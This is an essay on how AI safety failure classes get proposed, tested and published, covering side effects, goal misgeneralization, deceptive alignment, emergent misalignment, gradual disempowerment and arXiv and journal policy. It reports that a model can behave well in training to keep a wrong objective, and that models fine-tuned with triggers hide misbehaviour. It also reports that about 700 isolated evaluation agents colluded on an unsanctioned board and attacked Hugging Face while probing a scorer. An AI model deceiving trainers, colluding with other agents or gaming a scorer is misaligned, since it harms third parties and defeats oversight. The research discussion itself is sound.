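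Before AI had benchmarks, nobody could measure progress in the field, and researchers competed partly through hype. Koch and Peterson count the field's leaders among the worst offenders. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. If AI safety researchers could earn as much credit for an untested threat as for a tested one, some might likewise compete to describe the most frightening threat.

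## Failure classes proposed before they could be tested

Some threats attracted researchers long before anyone could test them. Goal misgeneralization was a theoretical argument for years before anyone ran experiments on it, and reward hacking was mostly a topic for theorists until machine learning researchers began designing tests for it. These two histories, and three others, give some idea of how long a threat goes untested and what leads to the first tests.

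Researchers usually begin with a proxy test, which measures something available now in place of a failure that nobody can yet observe. This is often the only way to start, but it risks proxy substitution, in which researchers come to treat the proxy as the failure itself. They then publish more and more papers without understanding the original threat much better.

### A cleaning robot and its vases

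In 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly written objective. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought this could lead to needlessly speculative arguments. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (a side effect) or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Their other three problems were supervising work that takes a lot of effort to check, exploring without doing damage, and coping with surroundings unlike those in training.

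"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" circulated as a preprint, and its first page names no conference or journal. Its concerns were older. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and they credit Amodei and colleagues with turning such concerns into a technical agenda. Reward hacking had already happened in practice. In one case, a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve a timekeeping circuit instead evolved a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. But most research on reward hacking had been theoretical, so Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments.

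For side effects, they suggested a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past many vases it hasn't been told to avoid. The vases would be in different places each time, so the agent couldn't memorise a safe route. For reward hacking, they wanted more realistic versions of the "delusion box", an earlier theoretical device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions and so appear to earn a high reward.

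Defining a side effect was harder than building a test environment full of breakable vases. One simple penalty is d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the world's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. An agent that minimised this penalty would resist every change, including changes made by people. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

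Another idea was to penalise empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions could give it over its future surroundings. Empowerment is measured in bits, so a button with two settings counts as one bit even if it cuts the power to a million houses. The penalty might also lead an agent to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that even a good measure of side effects would be a proxy for harm to other people's interests, because nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

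Seventeen months later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for problems including side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration. According to the practical guide *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), one task requires the agent to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its environment.

Irreversibility is easy to score in a grid, but it is not the same as harm. Frying an egg is irreversible but harmless, while cutting off a hospital's electricity for an hour is reversible but could kill someone. According to the guide, an agent can avoid bad side effects only if it understands the value of everything around it in relation to its goal. An agent could get a perfect score in the grid without understanding any of this. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out bad methods than for showing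 that a method is good, since one that fails in a small grid is unlikely to work in an office.

### Learned goals and the missing coin

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described a more abstract danger in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Training a neural network is a search for a network that performs well, and the network it finds might itself be an optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer.

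A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one its designers used in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It may learn to head for doors or for red things, and its training score will be the same either way. Later, in a building with blue doors and red furniture, it will head for a door only if it learned to head for doors.

Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well in training so that training won't change that objective. They thought this would require the system to have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, know what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

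Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the incentive with an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid while its trainers want it to reach corner A. It has two attempts in training and three after training ends. If it goes to B in training, the trainers' algorithm changes its objective, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and can reach B in all three later attempts. The example assumes an agent that understands its whole situation, and they described their work as "still only speculative".

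This paper, too, appeared as a preprint, and people had discussed related ideas in public since at least 2016. The failure class it proposed was hard to test because it is defined by a system's internal structure. An experimenter who watched an agent run towards something red would learn what it did, but not whether it had searched for a plan. Researchers had few tools for looking inside a network, and nobody had a formal definition of optimization to check against.

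In May 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues described a case they could test in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents made this mistake less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, up to 11%.

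Three other experiments gave similar results. An agent trained to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another, trained to find a yellow gem, went to a yellow star rather than a red gem. A third, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when it already had more than it could use.

A later version of the paper examined the CoinRun agent more closely. One component of the agent chose its moves, and another estimated how much reward to expect. The estimate was highest at the wall that ends the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two components had therefore learned different wrong goals. The one that estimated reward had learned to reach the wall, and the one that chose moves had learned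 to keep moving right.

The team didn't have to wait for better technology. They adapted a set of games that other researchers had released in 2019, and each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Two of the four experiments built on ideas that other people had published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019 and 2020. The team met through AI Safety Camp, which also helped fund the work. Much of the nearly two-year delay seems to have been a wait for somebody to do the experiments. Publication incentives could explain that wait, but so could the field being small and having more ideas than people to test them.

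ICML listed an early version, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in 2021 and published the full paper in 2022. By then the team had replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", a term from Rohin Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The team wanted to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and to stop using two names for one phenomenon. Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment, with the same result.

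The experiments tested only part of the 2019 argument. The 2022 version states that the work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization. An agent that always runs to the right need not be searching for anything, and it is not deceiving anyone. The team defined goals by behavior, so an agent has a goal if describing it as having one helps predict what it does. They added a formal version, which compares how well a goal-seeking agent and a simple device would each explain a sequence of moves. In a small grid, it gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent heading for the wrong place, and 0.07 to one that had got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

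This proxy led to a real discovery, because goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and matters in its own right. But researchers soon began trying to pass the test itself. *CoinRun* (2023) is subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" and presents a method that gets an agent to pursue the coin. The agent kept learning in the altered levels, but received no information about rewards there. This is progress on CoinRun and perhaps on similar problems, but it doesn't show whether a much more capable system has learned the goal its designers intended, which is the question that led researchers to move the coin.

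Researchers later studied deception more directly by building model organisms, in this case systems they trained to deceive. They can use a model organism to show that a deceptive system is possible and to test whether a given safety method removes the deception. Because they put the deception there themselves, they can't use it to learn how often ordinary training would produce such a system. Silva and Oduro's count showed that few papers on model organisms have reached the main tracks.

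### An accident with insecure code

Emergent misalignment began as an experimental result, with no earlier paper arguing for it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples, to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans and by giving malicious advice.

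Betley and colleagues called this "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides. It came out of an earlier project on whether language models are aware of behaviors they have learned. When they asked the fine-tuned model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no, and they then found misaligned behavior in other contexts.

Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original rarely did. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Because the questions were selected, the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

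The control experiments make the result much more convincing. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues trained ten insecure models with different random seeds and six of each control, so one odd training run is unlikely to explain the difference. In another experiment, they trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. These models were misaligned only when given the trigger, so someone who tested them without knowing it would have found nothing wrong.

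The emergent misalignment researchers also tested jailbroken models, which didn't show the same misaligned behavior either. This gave reviewers evidence that emergent misalignment was not just jailbreaking. A researcher proposing an untestable threat model can't offer evidence of this kind.

It is less clear how many people predicted the effect. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about later research on it, says that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. Such a survey would be useful evidence because people can't decide later that the result was obvious, but a blog's second-hand summary is weak support for it. The researchers' own surprise is better documented, since the abstract of their Nature article calls the phenomenon "unexpected".

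*Emergent Misalignment* moved through peer review quickly. The preprint is dated 24 February 2025, and a workshop version appeared at ICLR that year. Betley and colleagues presented the paper at ICML on 15 July as both an oral presentation and a spotlight poster. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published a further account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature* on 14 January, less than eleven months after the preprint. They still could not fully explain the effect and called for a science of alignment that could predict such results.

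*Nature* also published the reviews, in the *Peer Review File*. The first referee summarises the main finding and then lists conditions under which the effect doesn't appear. Like the reviewer of the hypothetical jailbreak defence, this referee had results to compare.

Reviewers at a leading conference and a leading journal therefore accepted a surprising new failure with no theory behind it. This is strong evidence against the idea that reviewers dislike all new failure classes. It fits well with Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which people who judge finished work welcome results that change their minds. Emergent misalignment also involved no proxy substitution at the start, because the failure was whatever the experiment had found. Follow-up papers could start from the same procedure, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (July 2025) says it builds directly on the original study.

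### Losing influence a little at a time

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. As AI takes over more of the work that keeps society running, people would gradually lose influence over its main institutions, even without a single breakthrough or a hostile system. Earlier researchers had studied how AI might affect particular parts of society, and Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to all of them together.

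A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on workers has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems did most of the work and their owners paid most of the taxes, that reason would be weaker, even if laws and elections stayed the same. An economist could study parts of this, such as how governments treat citizens whose taxes they don't need. But the full claim is hard to test because it concerns many institutions changing together over years, and there is no similar society without AI for comparison.

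The preprint appeared in January 2025. The argument went through peer review on a position track, which ICML did not yet offer when Amodei et al. and Hubinger et al. wrote their papers.

Critics can examine an argument like this without a benchmark. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) challenges the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It also points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Critics can check that assumption now against evidence about computing power, investment and regulation, even though they can't check the whole threat model.

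In 2026, researchers looked for patterns of disempowerment in individual conversations with an AI system. Studying conversations instead of society as a whole makes counting possible, but it changes the claim. A person who lets a chatbot decide whether they should leave their marriage has given up some control over their own life. Millions of such conversations could affect politics or culture, but the conversations alone don't show that effect.

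Society could also lose influence without any troubling conversations. In the tax example, a government might stop needing its citizens even if they use chatbots only for recipes and homework. A low count of disempowering conversations would therefore do little to reassure Kulveit and colleagues, and a high count would only partly support their argument. The study is most useful as research on how chatbots affect the people who use them, a different problem that deserves attention whether or not the larger argument is right.

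### Seven hundred agents

Multi-agent failures arise when several AI systems interact, so a developer who tests each system alone could miss them. Researchers had described such failures in reports before they had a serious real-world case, but few main-track papers covered them.

The case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

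This is far stronger evidence than a scenario, because it happened to a real company and no researcher designed it to illustrate a threat. But an incident is harder to interpret than an experiment. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which sounds a lot like reward hacking. To measure the effect of the group, researchers would have to run the same evaluation with one agent, a few, and many that really couldn't communicate. If a single agent attacked just as often, the incident would be an established failure on a larger scale. If only large groups attacked, warnings about multi-agent failures would be much better supported.

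### Comparing the histories

The table compares what each idea's first test or evidence measured with what its proponents were worried about.

| Failure class | Where it appeared | First test or evidence | What that measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Preprint, June 2016 | Grid tasks, November 2017 | Irreversible changes in a toy world |
| Learned goals and deception | Preprint, June 2019 | Video games, May 2021 | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but not internal search or deception |
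| Emergent misalignment | Preprint, February 2025 | The original experiment | The failure itself |
| Gradual disempowerment | Preprint, January 2025, then a position track | Conversation study, 2026 | Effects on individuals, but not on institutions |
| Multi-agent failures | Reports | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | A real group failure, without a comparison group |

The delays of 17 and 23 months for the first two depend on when one starts counting. People were discussing learned goals in public by 2016, and counting from then, the delay before an experiment was closer to five years. Deceptive alignment, the part of the 2019 paper that most worried its authors, took longer to test than the part about goals.

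The main-track acceptances in these histories went to experimental papers. ICML published the goal misgeneralization and emergent misalignment papers, while the arguments of 2016 and 2019 spread as preprints. Reviewers may have wanted results, or Amodei, Hubinger and their colleagues may never have submitted to a main track because they could reach their readers without one. The record of these papers doesn't show which explanation is right, and five cases would be too few to settle it anyway.

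Peer review doesn't seem to have stopped either argument from being influential. Koch, Langosco and colleagues named the 2019 preprint as the main inspiration for their work. They also hoped a demonstration would convince machine learning researchers outside the alignment community. Many people within that community already considered the problem obvious.

The two ICML papers also suggest different answers to whether speculation helps researchers find failures. Koch and colleagues adapted games designed to measure how well agents generalise, but the standard version of CoinRun left the coin at the end of every level. An argument about learned goals gave researchers a reason to move it, so a field that discouraged untested arguments might have missed the discovery. Betley and colleagues, however, needed no threat model to find emergent misalignment. They needed a model to experiment on and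 the curiosity to ask it a strange question, and a field that produced only arguments would have missed what they found.

### The projection problem

Some critics think that tests on current models change a threat even more than these histories suggest. They call this the projection problem. A researcher starts with a threat model meant for superintelligent AI, perhaps a system that hides its goals for years, and tests it on a current language model. The critics say that today's models lack the abilities the threat requires, because a model that changes its answer when a question is slightly reworded can hardly carry out a long deception.

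The critics argue that a model given two conflicting objectives will reason its way to an action that serves one of them. The action may look deceptive, and the researcher may report an early sign of a scheming AI. In their view, the researcher has learned only that the model can reason through a scenario and that its training doesn't reliably resolve conflicts. They compare this inference to predicting that future AI will be deeply spiritual because a chatbot can write well about the oneness of all things.

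The critics distinguish a misaligned system, which pursues goals of its own, from a failure to align one, which is an engineering fault. They think papers often find an engineering fault but describe it as a system pursuing its own goals. They also think much research on current models is really product safety, which companies have commercial reasons to pay for. A researcher could therefore start with a neglected danger, choose a version of it that is testable today, and end up doing work a company would have done anyway.

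They are right to warn that a result from one constructed scenario is weak evidence about the goals of a far more capable system. But an engineering fault can be a serious failure class. Emergent misalignment matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model, whether or not the model has goals in any deep sense.

The critics' doubt that current models could coordinate also looks wrong now that about 700 agents have joined in the same attack. That doesn't show that any of them could keep up a deception for years, so the objection still applies to the more demanding threat models. Researchers therefore have to check which abilities a threat requires and whether current systems have them, and repeat the check as new models come out.

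Good controls can reduce the problem. If a model acts deceptively only when the scenario reads like a story about a deceptive AI, the story is probably the cause. That explanation becomes less plausible if the model acts deceptively across many differently worded scenarios, including dull ones. Betley and colleagues used a similar control when they changed the stated reason for insecure code, and the misalignment disappeared. This showed that the context of the training examples mattered, which they couldn't have learned from the rate of bad answers alone.

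### Ideas that left no history

All five histories concern ideas that people still discuss, so they are a biased sample. A failure class that nobody managed to test usually leaves no experiments or follow-up papers to study. Anyone who looks only at the surviving ideas will overestimate an untested idea's chances of being tested and underestimate the likely wait.

Suppose researchers proposed 40 failure classes over five years, and 4 of them were tested within two years of being proposed. A historian who began with today's established threat models would find those 4 and might conclude that new failure classes usually get tested within two years. The historian would miss the other 36, which were still untested or had been abandoned. CoinRun is therefore little reason to expect a test of the failure class in the paper about AI systems that train their successors, because nobody knows how many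 similar papers have gone untested.

Many of the missing ideas were not worth keeping. Some would have rested on a confusion, some would have restated a known failure in new words, and some would have assumed a kind of AI that nobody built. If a field never dropped such ideas, its researchers would spend their time refuting them. The harm done by publication incentives therefore depends on how many good ideas were abandoned, not on the total number. The people best placed to judge which ideas were good are often the ones who ignored them at the time.

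Changes in terminology make the count harder still. Before 2019, people worried about "optimization daemons", and Hubinger and colleagues introduced "mesa-optimization" partly to replace that term, which they found misleading. The idea became one of the best-known arguments in the field, but a search for the old name would suggest that it had died out. Similarly, "goal misgeneralization" replaced "objective robustness" within about a year.

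A fairer study would start with the proposals instead of the successes. Researchers could collect every forum post, preprint and workshop paper from a fixed period that proposes a way for AI to fail, then have several readers decide which ones describe distinct failure classes. They would follow each idea under all its later names and record whether anyone tested it, whether the test matched the original claim, and whether its author submitted it for peer review. The readers would recognise the famous ideas, so their judgements of quality would be least reliable for those. The study would also miss ideas that people never wrote down, which publication incentives may have affected most.

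## Publishing a failure class that cannot yet be tested

Reviewers have good reasons to ask for a test. Checking a careful argument about a future failure can take a day and still leave the reviewer undecided, while anyone with a language model can produce a plausible-looking argument in minutes.

Suppose researchers propose 100 new failure classes, of which 10 are real. Reviewers who judge by the argument alone approve 60% of the real ones and 10% of the mistaken ones, or 6 real and 9 mistaken. Then language models help people write 900 more mistaken proposals that look just as good. The same reviewers would now approve 6 real failure classes and 99 mistaken ones. If they instead required a test that 60% of the real ones and 1% of the mistaken ones could pass, they would approve 6 real and about 10 mistaken. These numbers are invented, and they leave out real failure classes that have no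 test, all of which the reviewers would reject under this requirement.

Without a test, busy readers also tend to rely on the author's name. According to the news site 404 Media, the preprint server arXiv used to make exceptions for some review articles, which survey existing research, if they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. An unknown student has a better chance with a good experiment than with a good argument.

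Tests may become a weaker filter, though. AI agents can already run alignment experiments for a few dollars an hour, and an author can adjust a toy experiment until it shows the failure. A test that someone else designed is harder to manipulate, but a new failure class has no such test.

### arXiv's rule on position papers

In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, authors must submit proof of this, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

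arXiv's main reason was volume. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and it blamed language models for making papers without new results so easy to write. Its moderators are volunteers who can't assess papers in depth, so it now leaves that to journals and conferences. The hundreds a month were review articles, however, and neither news report gives a separate count for position papers. Authors of original arguments may be paying for a problem that other people's literature surveys caused.

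arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement, because it had never officially accepted either kind of paper and moderators had let some through at their discretion. Its *Policies for specific content types* also exclude opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work. The 2025 rule covers only computer science, although other sections may copy it. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including research on the social effects of technology.

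Acceptance therefore depends a lot on whether a moderator sees a paper about a new failure class as research or as opinion. *Moderating principles* (2022), a blog post by the moderator of arXiv's section on computation and language, gives some idea of how one moderator decided. He accepted papers that answer a specific question, for example by proving a proposition, and didn't require the answer to be interesting or even correct. He usually turned down short papers that sketched an idea without results, though he said a fully worked-out proposal might qualify. These were his own policies, and they predate the 2025 rule. By his standard, adding a small mathematical model to the paper about AI systems training their successors would help it more than adding five pages of argument.

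The same moderator typically rejected papers that combined his subject with something very distant, such as a theory of meaning based on quantum gravity, because he had no time to work out whether they made sense. He admitted that he might be turning away a great breakthrough. Polanyi defended referees who ignore implausible claims on much the same grounds. But those referees worked for journals, and authors could once count on a preprint server to take what journals refused.

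arXiv has since added other restrictions. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text they clearly haven't checked, for instance with invented references or leftover chatbot instructions. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that after the ban those authors will need peer review before arXiv takes any further paper from them. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap and reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier. Few people write more than two papers on new failure classes in a month, so this limit should hardly affect them, and it might leave moderators more time for unusual papers.

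The 2025 rule mostly affects people who used arXiv to put an argument on record before anyone had reviewed it. They could post a paper the day they finished it, and other researchers could cite it the next week. Now they have to wait at least three months for a conference decision, and longer if the conference rejects the paper. Laboratory employees can publish on their company's site. Stanford University offers its authors a repository that gives each preprint a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to cite. Independent researchers have neither option, though they can still post on a forum.

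The arguments about side effects, learned goals and gradual disempowerment all spread as preprints, and a moderator today might still class all three as research. But someone with a comparable idea can't be sure of that, and might reasonably write about jailbreaks instead.

### Where an argument can go

An author with an argument and no test can try several other routes.

| Route | What the author needs | What the author gets |
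|---|---|---|
| Position track | A case for what researchers should do, and approval from reviewers | A peer-reviewed acceptance, which should also satisfy arXiv |
| Forum post | An account, or members' trust for the Alignment Forum | Quick public criticism, but little formal credit |
| Laboratory report | A job at the laboratory and its permission to publish | A large audience, but no independent review |
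| Alignment Journal | A precise theoretical or conceptual claim, and usually a preprint | A permanent, citable article in a journal that has yet to build a reputation |

arXiv's rule has made position tracks more important. If an average paper had the 8% chance of the 2025 NeurIPS track at each attempt, it would have a 22% chance of acceptance within three attempts, which could take more than a year. Before the rule, a rejected author still had a preprint. Now a rejection can also keep the paper off arXiv. The less selective standard that NeurIPS promised for 2026 would make this much less of a problem.

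An author can publish on a forum immediately, and readers may find the main weakness within hours. But while a popular post can attract dozens of detailed objections, an unfashionable one may get none, and its author can't tell whether readers found it convincing or never opened it. Experts who comment usually get no professional credit. A forum post can still lead to a paper, as happened with two of the goal misgeneralization experiments, but someone else may then get the credit that matters to a hiring committee.

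Laboratory reports suit failures that researchers notice while working with unreleased models, if the company agrees to publication. Outsiders can use this route only with a collaborator inside the company.

### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 researchers announced the Alignment Journal, partly because they thought machine learning conferences served foundational alignment work badly. They planned to start with conceptual and theoretical research that needs closer review than a blog post gets but doesn't improve a benchmark score. The journal's managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. It launched with eight senior editors, who decide what to publish, and seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who both worked on alignment at OpenAI. By early autumn it was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It has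 no acceptance rate or citation record yet.

The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. These include theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks, and conceptual arguments precise enough to be wrong. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors will normally decline benchmark papers without review, along with papers on attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. They would therefore probably decline the jailbreak defence in the earlier example without review, while the paper about successor systems would at least be eligible.

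Reviewers will judge whether a paper is correct, improves understanding of intelligent systems, and is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors also want negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. Very few places would publish such a failure, though reading about it could save the next person a year.

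Paying reviewers may matter more for this journal than for a conference, because checking an argument takes longer than checking a table of results. The organisers proposed to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. One reviewer of each accepted paper would earn extra for writing a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. The organisers had paid reviewers smaller amounts for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. The first reports arrived promptly, but later replies were slow. Conference deadlines may explain the promptness as well as the payments do.

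The journal also plans to announce submissions publicly so that researchers can volunteer to review them. This could help with a new failure class, which has no established specialists for an editor to approach. The volunteers might be unusually sympathetic to the submission, but editors will still choose among them.

The journal is currently unlikely to review papers on the effects of AI on society or on governance, which could exclude work like *Gradual Disempowerment*. When a forum reader asked about very speculative philosophy, the organisers replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal in a technical field. They may be right, but they face some of the same pressure as the conferences they criticise, because authors will want to publish in the journal only if outsiders respect it.

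Most authors must also post a preprint before submitting. The journal accepts preprints from several servers besides arXiv, including PhilPapers, which serves philosophers, and it exempts papers that the appropriate server doesn't allow. arXiv's rule therefore shouldn't stop anyone from submitting, but academics outside philosophy may be less likely to notice a paper that isn't on arXiv.

### What to offer instead of a test

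The paper about successor systems can't include an experiment showing that one kind of error goes uncaught, because a long enough chain of systems can't yet be run. It could still include a formal model, a model organism, an early warning sign, a recorded forecast and a statement of what would refute the claim.

A formal model forces the author to say exactly how the failure happens. Let m be the share of these errors that one generation misses. The next generation learns from its predecessor's verdicts, so each missed error teaches it that this kind of error is acceptable. It can only unlearn something it would otherwise have caught, which is the remaining share, 1 − m. A simple version of the process is

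m′ = m + am(1 − m)

where m′ is the share that the next generation misses and a is how strongly the lesson carries over. If the first generation misses 1% of the errors and a is 0.2, the share rises to 1.7% after three generations, 5.9% after ten, 29% after twenty and 75% after thirty. The model explains why a short experiment might find nothing alarming.

The model also shows what would prevent the failure. Suppose outside auditors repair a fraction r of the blind spot in each generation, which subtracts rm from the right-hand side. If r is at least as large as a, the blind spot shrinks. If r is smaller, the share of missed errors settles at 1 − r/a, so with a = 0.2, repairing 5% per generation would still leave it at 75%. A reviewer can check this algebra and dispute the assumptions, which the original prose didn't allow. But the model provides no evidence that a is above zero in real training.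 The paper also has to explain why this equation is reasonable, because a different one can make the failure disappear.

To test whether blind spots pass from one generation of models to the next, the author could build a model organism by training a small model to overlook one kind of error, such as wrong dates. That model would grade the training of a successor, which would then grade the next, for a few generations. She would also run a second chain with the same data but shuffled verdicts, so that the successors couldn't learn from them which errors carry no penalty. If the models miss wrong dates more and more often only in the first chain, the proposed mechanism works at least in small models. If both chains get worse equally, something else is responsible, such as a general loss of quality from training on AI output.

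This experiment would give a main-track reviewer results to assess, and it would take weeks instead of dozens of generations. Like any model-organism experiment, it couldn't show that ordinary training would produce the failure.

An early warning sign should appear in real systems well before the failure does serious damage. Here, a company could plant known errors in the work its models check and compare how many successive generations miss. Misses should increase mainly for the kinds of error that the previous generation overlooked. In the paper's model, the share of missed errors would rise from 1% to 1.7% in three generations. Detecting this rise four times out of five would take about 4,000 planted errors in each of the two generations compared. The author probably can't run this test herself, but she can specify in the paper what a company would need to measure.

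Recording a forecast takes almost no effort and keeps anyone from later claiming to have known the answer all along. The author could write, with a date, that she is 90% confident the miss rate will at least double within five generations in the first published chain that has no outside audits. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. She would score 0.01 if she was right and 0.81 if she was wrong, while a reviewer who had put the chance at 10% would get the opposite scores.

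One forecast isn't enough to tell insight from luck, and this one would never resolve if nobody published such a chain. A forecast also can't help the paper pass review, because the outcome comes after the decision. Forecasts would help authors more if employers and funders looked up old ones when deciding whom to support.

The author should also state what would change her mind. For example, she could say that the claim fails if the miss rate stays flat over ten generations of small models with no outside audits, or if it rises just as fast when the verdicts are shuffled. "The claim is wrong if chains of superhuman systems stay reliable for fifty generations" is a poor condition because nobody can check it in time. Committing to a test on small models prevents her from arguing later that they never counted. If she believes they don't count, she should say so at the start, so that readers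 know the claim is further from a test than it looked.

These substitutes can also lead to proxy substitution. Other researchers may compete for the lowest miss rate on planted date errors, much as they set out to solve CoinRun. The author can reduce that risk by listing which parts of the argument each piece of evidence does not address.

### Stricter standards for claims of safety

Reviewers also need some idea of how much evidence to demand. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment needs different standards from mainstream machine learning. Machine learning papers usually show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas alignment researchers often need to show that a system won't do something, even in the worst case and perhaps while it is trying to hide the behavior. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent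 in a machine learning paper but may not be enough for alignment, because the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for papers, with a rubric that scores each as absent, partial or met. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data where this is safe, report failed experiments, and match the strength of each claim to its evidence. For any major safety claim, they would arrange at least one independent replication by people trying to break the result. They would keep a record of what they don't know and label speculation clearly.

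There is little evidence so far that current papers fall short. Navaie coded ten alignment papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent check of its central claim, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations in some substance. If a quarter of all such papers had an independent check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. So the pilot suggests that independent checks are uncommon but is too small to show how uncommon. The full study will cover at least 30 papers, each coded by two people. In a separate audit of eight papers, agreement on the rubric had a kappa of 0.79, which is good evidence that people can apply it consistently but not that high-scoring papers are more reliable.

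The pilot covered papers on red-teaming, interpretability, robustness and training from human feedback. It had no category for conceptual work, so the results don't show how a paper proposing an untested failure class would score.

Such a paper could do well or badly under the code, depending on how reviewers applied it. A paper that warns of a possible failure makes a different claim from one that declares a system safe. If reviewers demanded hostile replication only from the second, an author could publish a warning as labelled conjecture, with its uncertainties listed, and still meet the principles that matter for it. That seems close to Navaie's intention, since the code ties evidence to the strength of the claim and includes tiers for different uses. But if a conference simply added up eight scores, the warning would lose marks that a routine jailbreak paper could easily earn, because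 an argument has no code to release and no experiment to replicate.

Lower demands on warnings also let through more false ones, which waste researchers' time. A false claim of safety is usually worse, because it can lead a company to release something dangerous, but false warnings are easy to produce in large numbers. Navaie's code would at least help reviewers reject some of them for overclaiming.

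Following the code would take time, so a researcher who followed it alone would publish less than competitors who didn't. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that venues, funders and laboratories could help solve. A student is unlikely to arrange a hostile replication before going on the job market unless employers start asking for one.

### Dai's case for obscure problems

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in November 2025 that researchers should make obscure problems legible before they solve more of the obvious ones. A problem is legible, in his sense, if company leaders and policymakers can readily see why it matters. They are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may well deploy one with an unsolved problem they don't understand.

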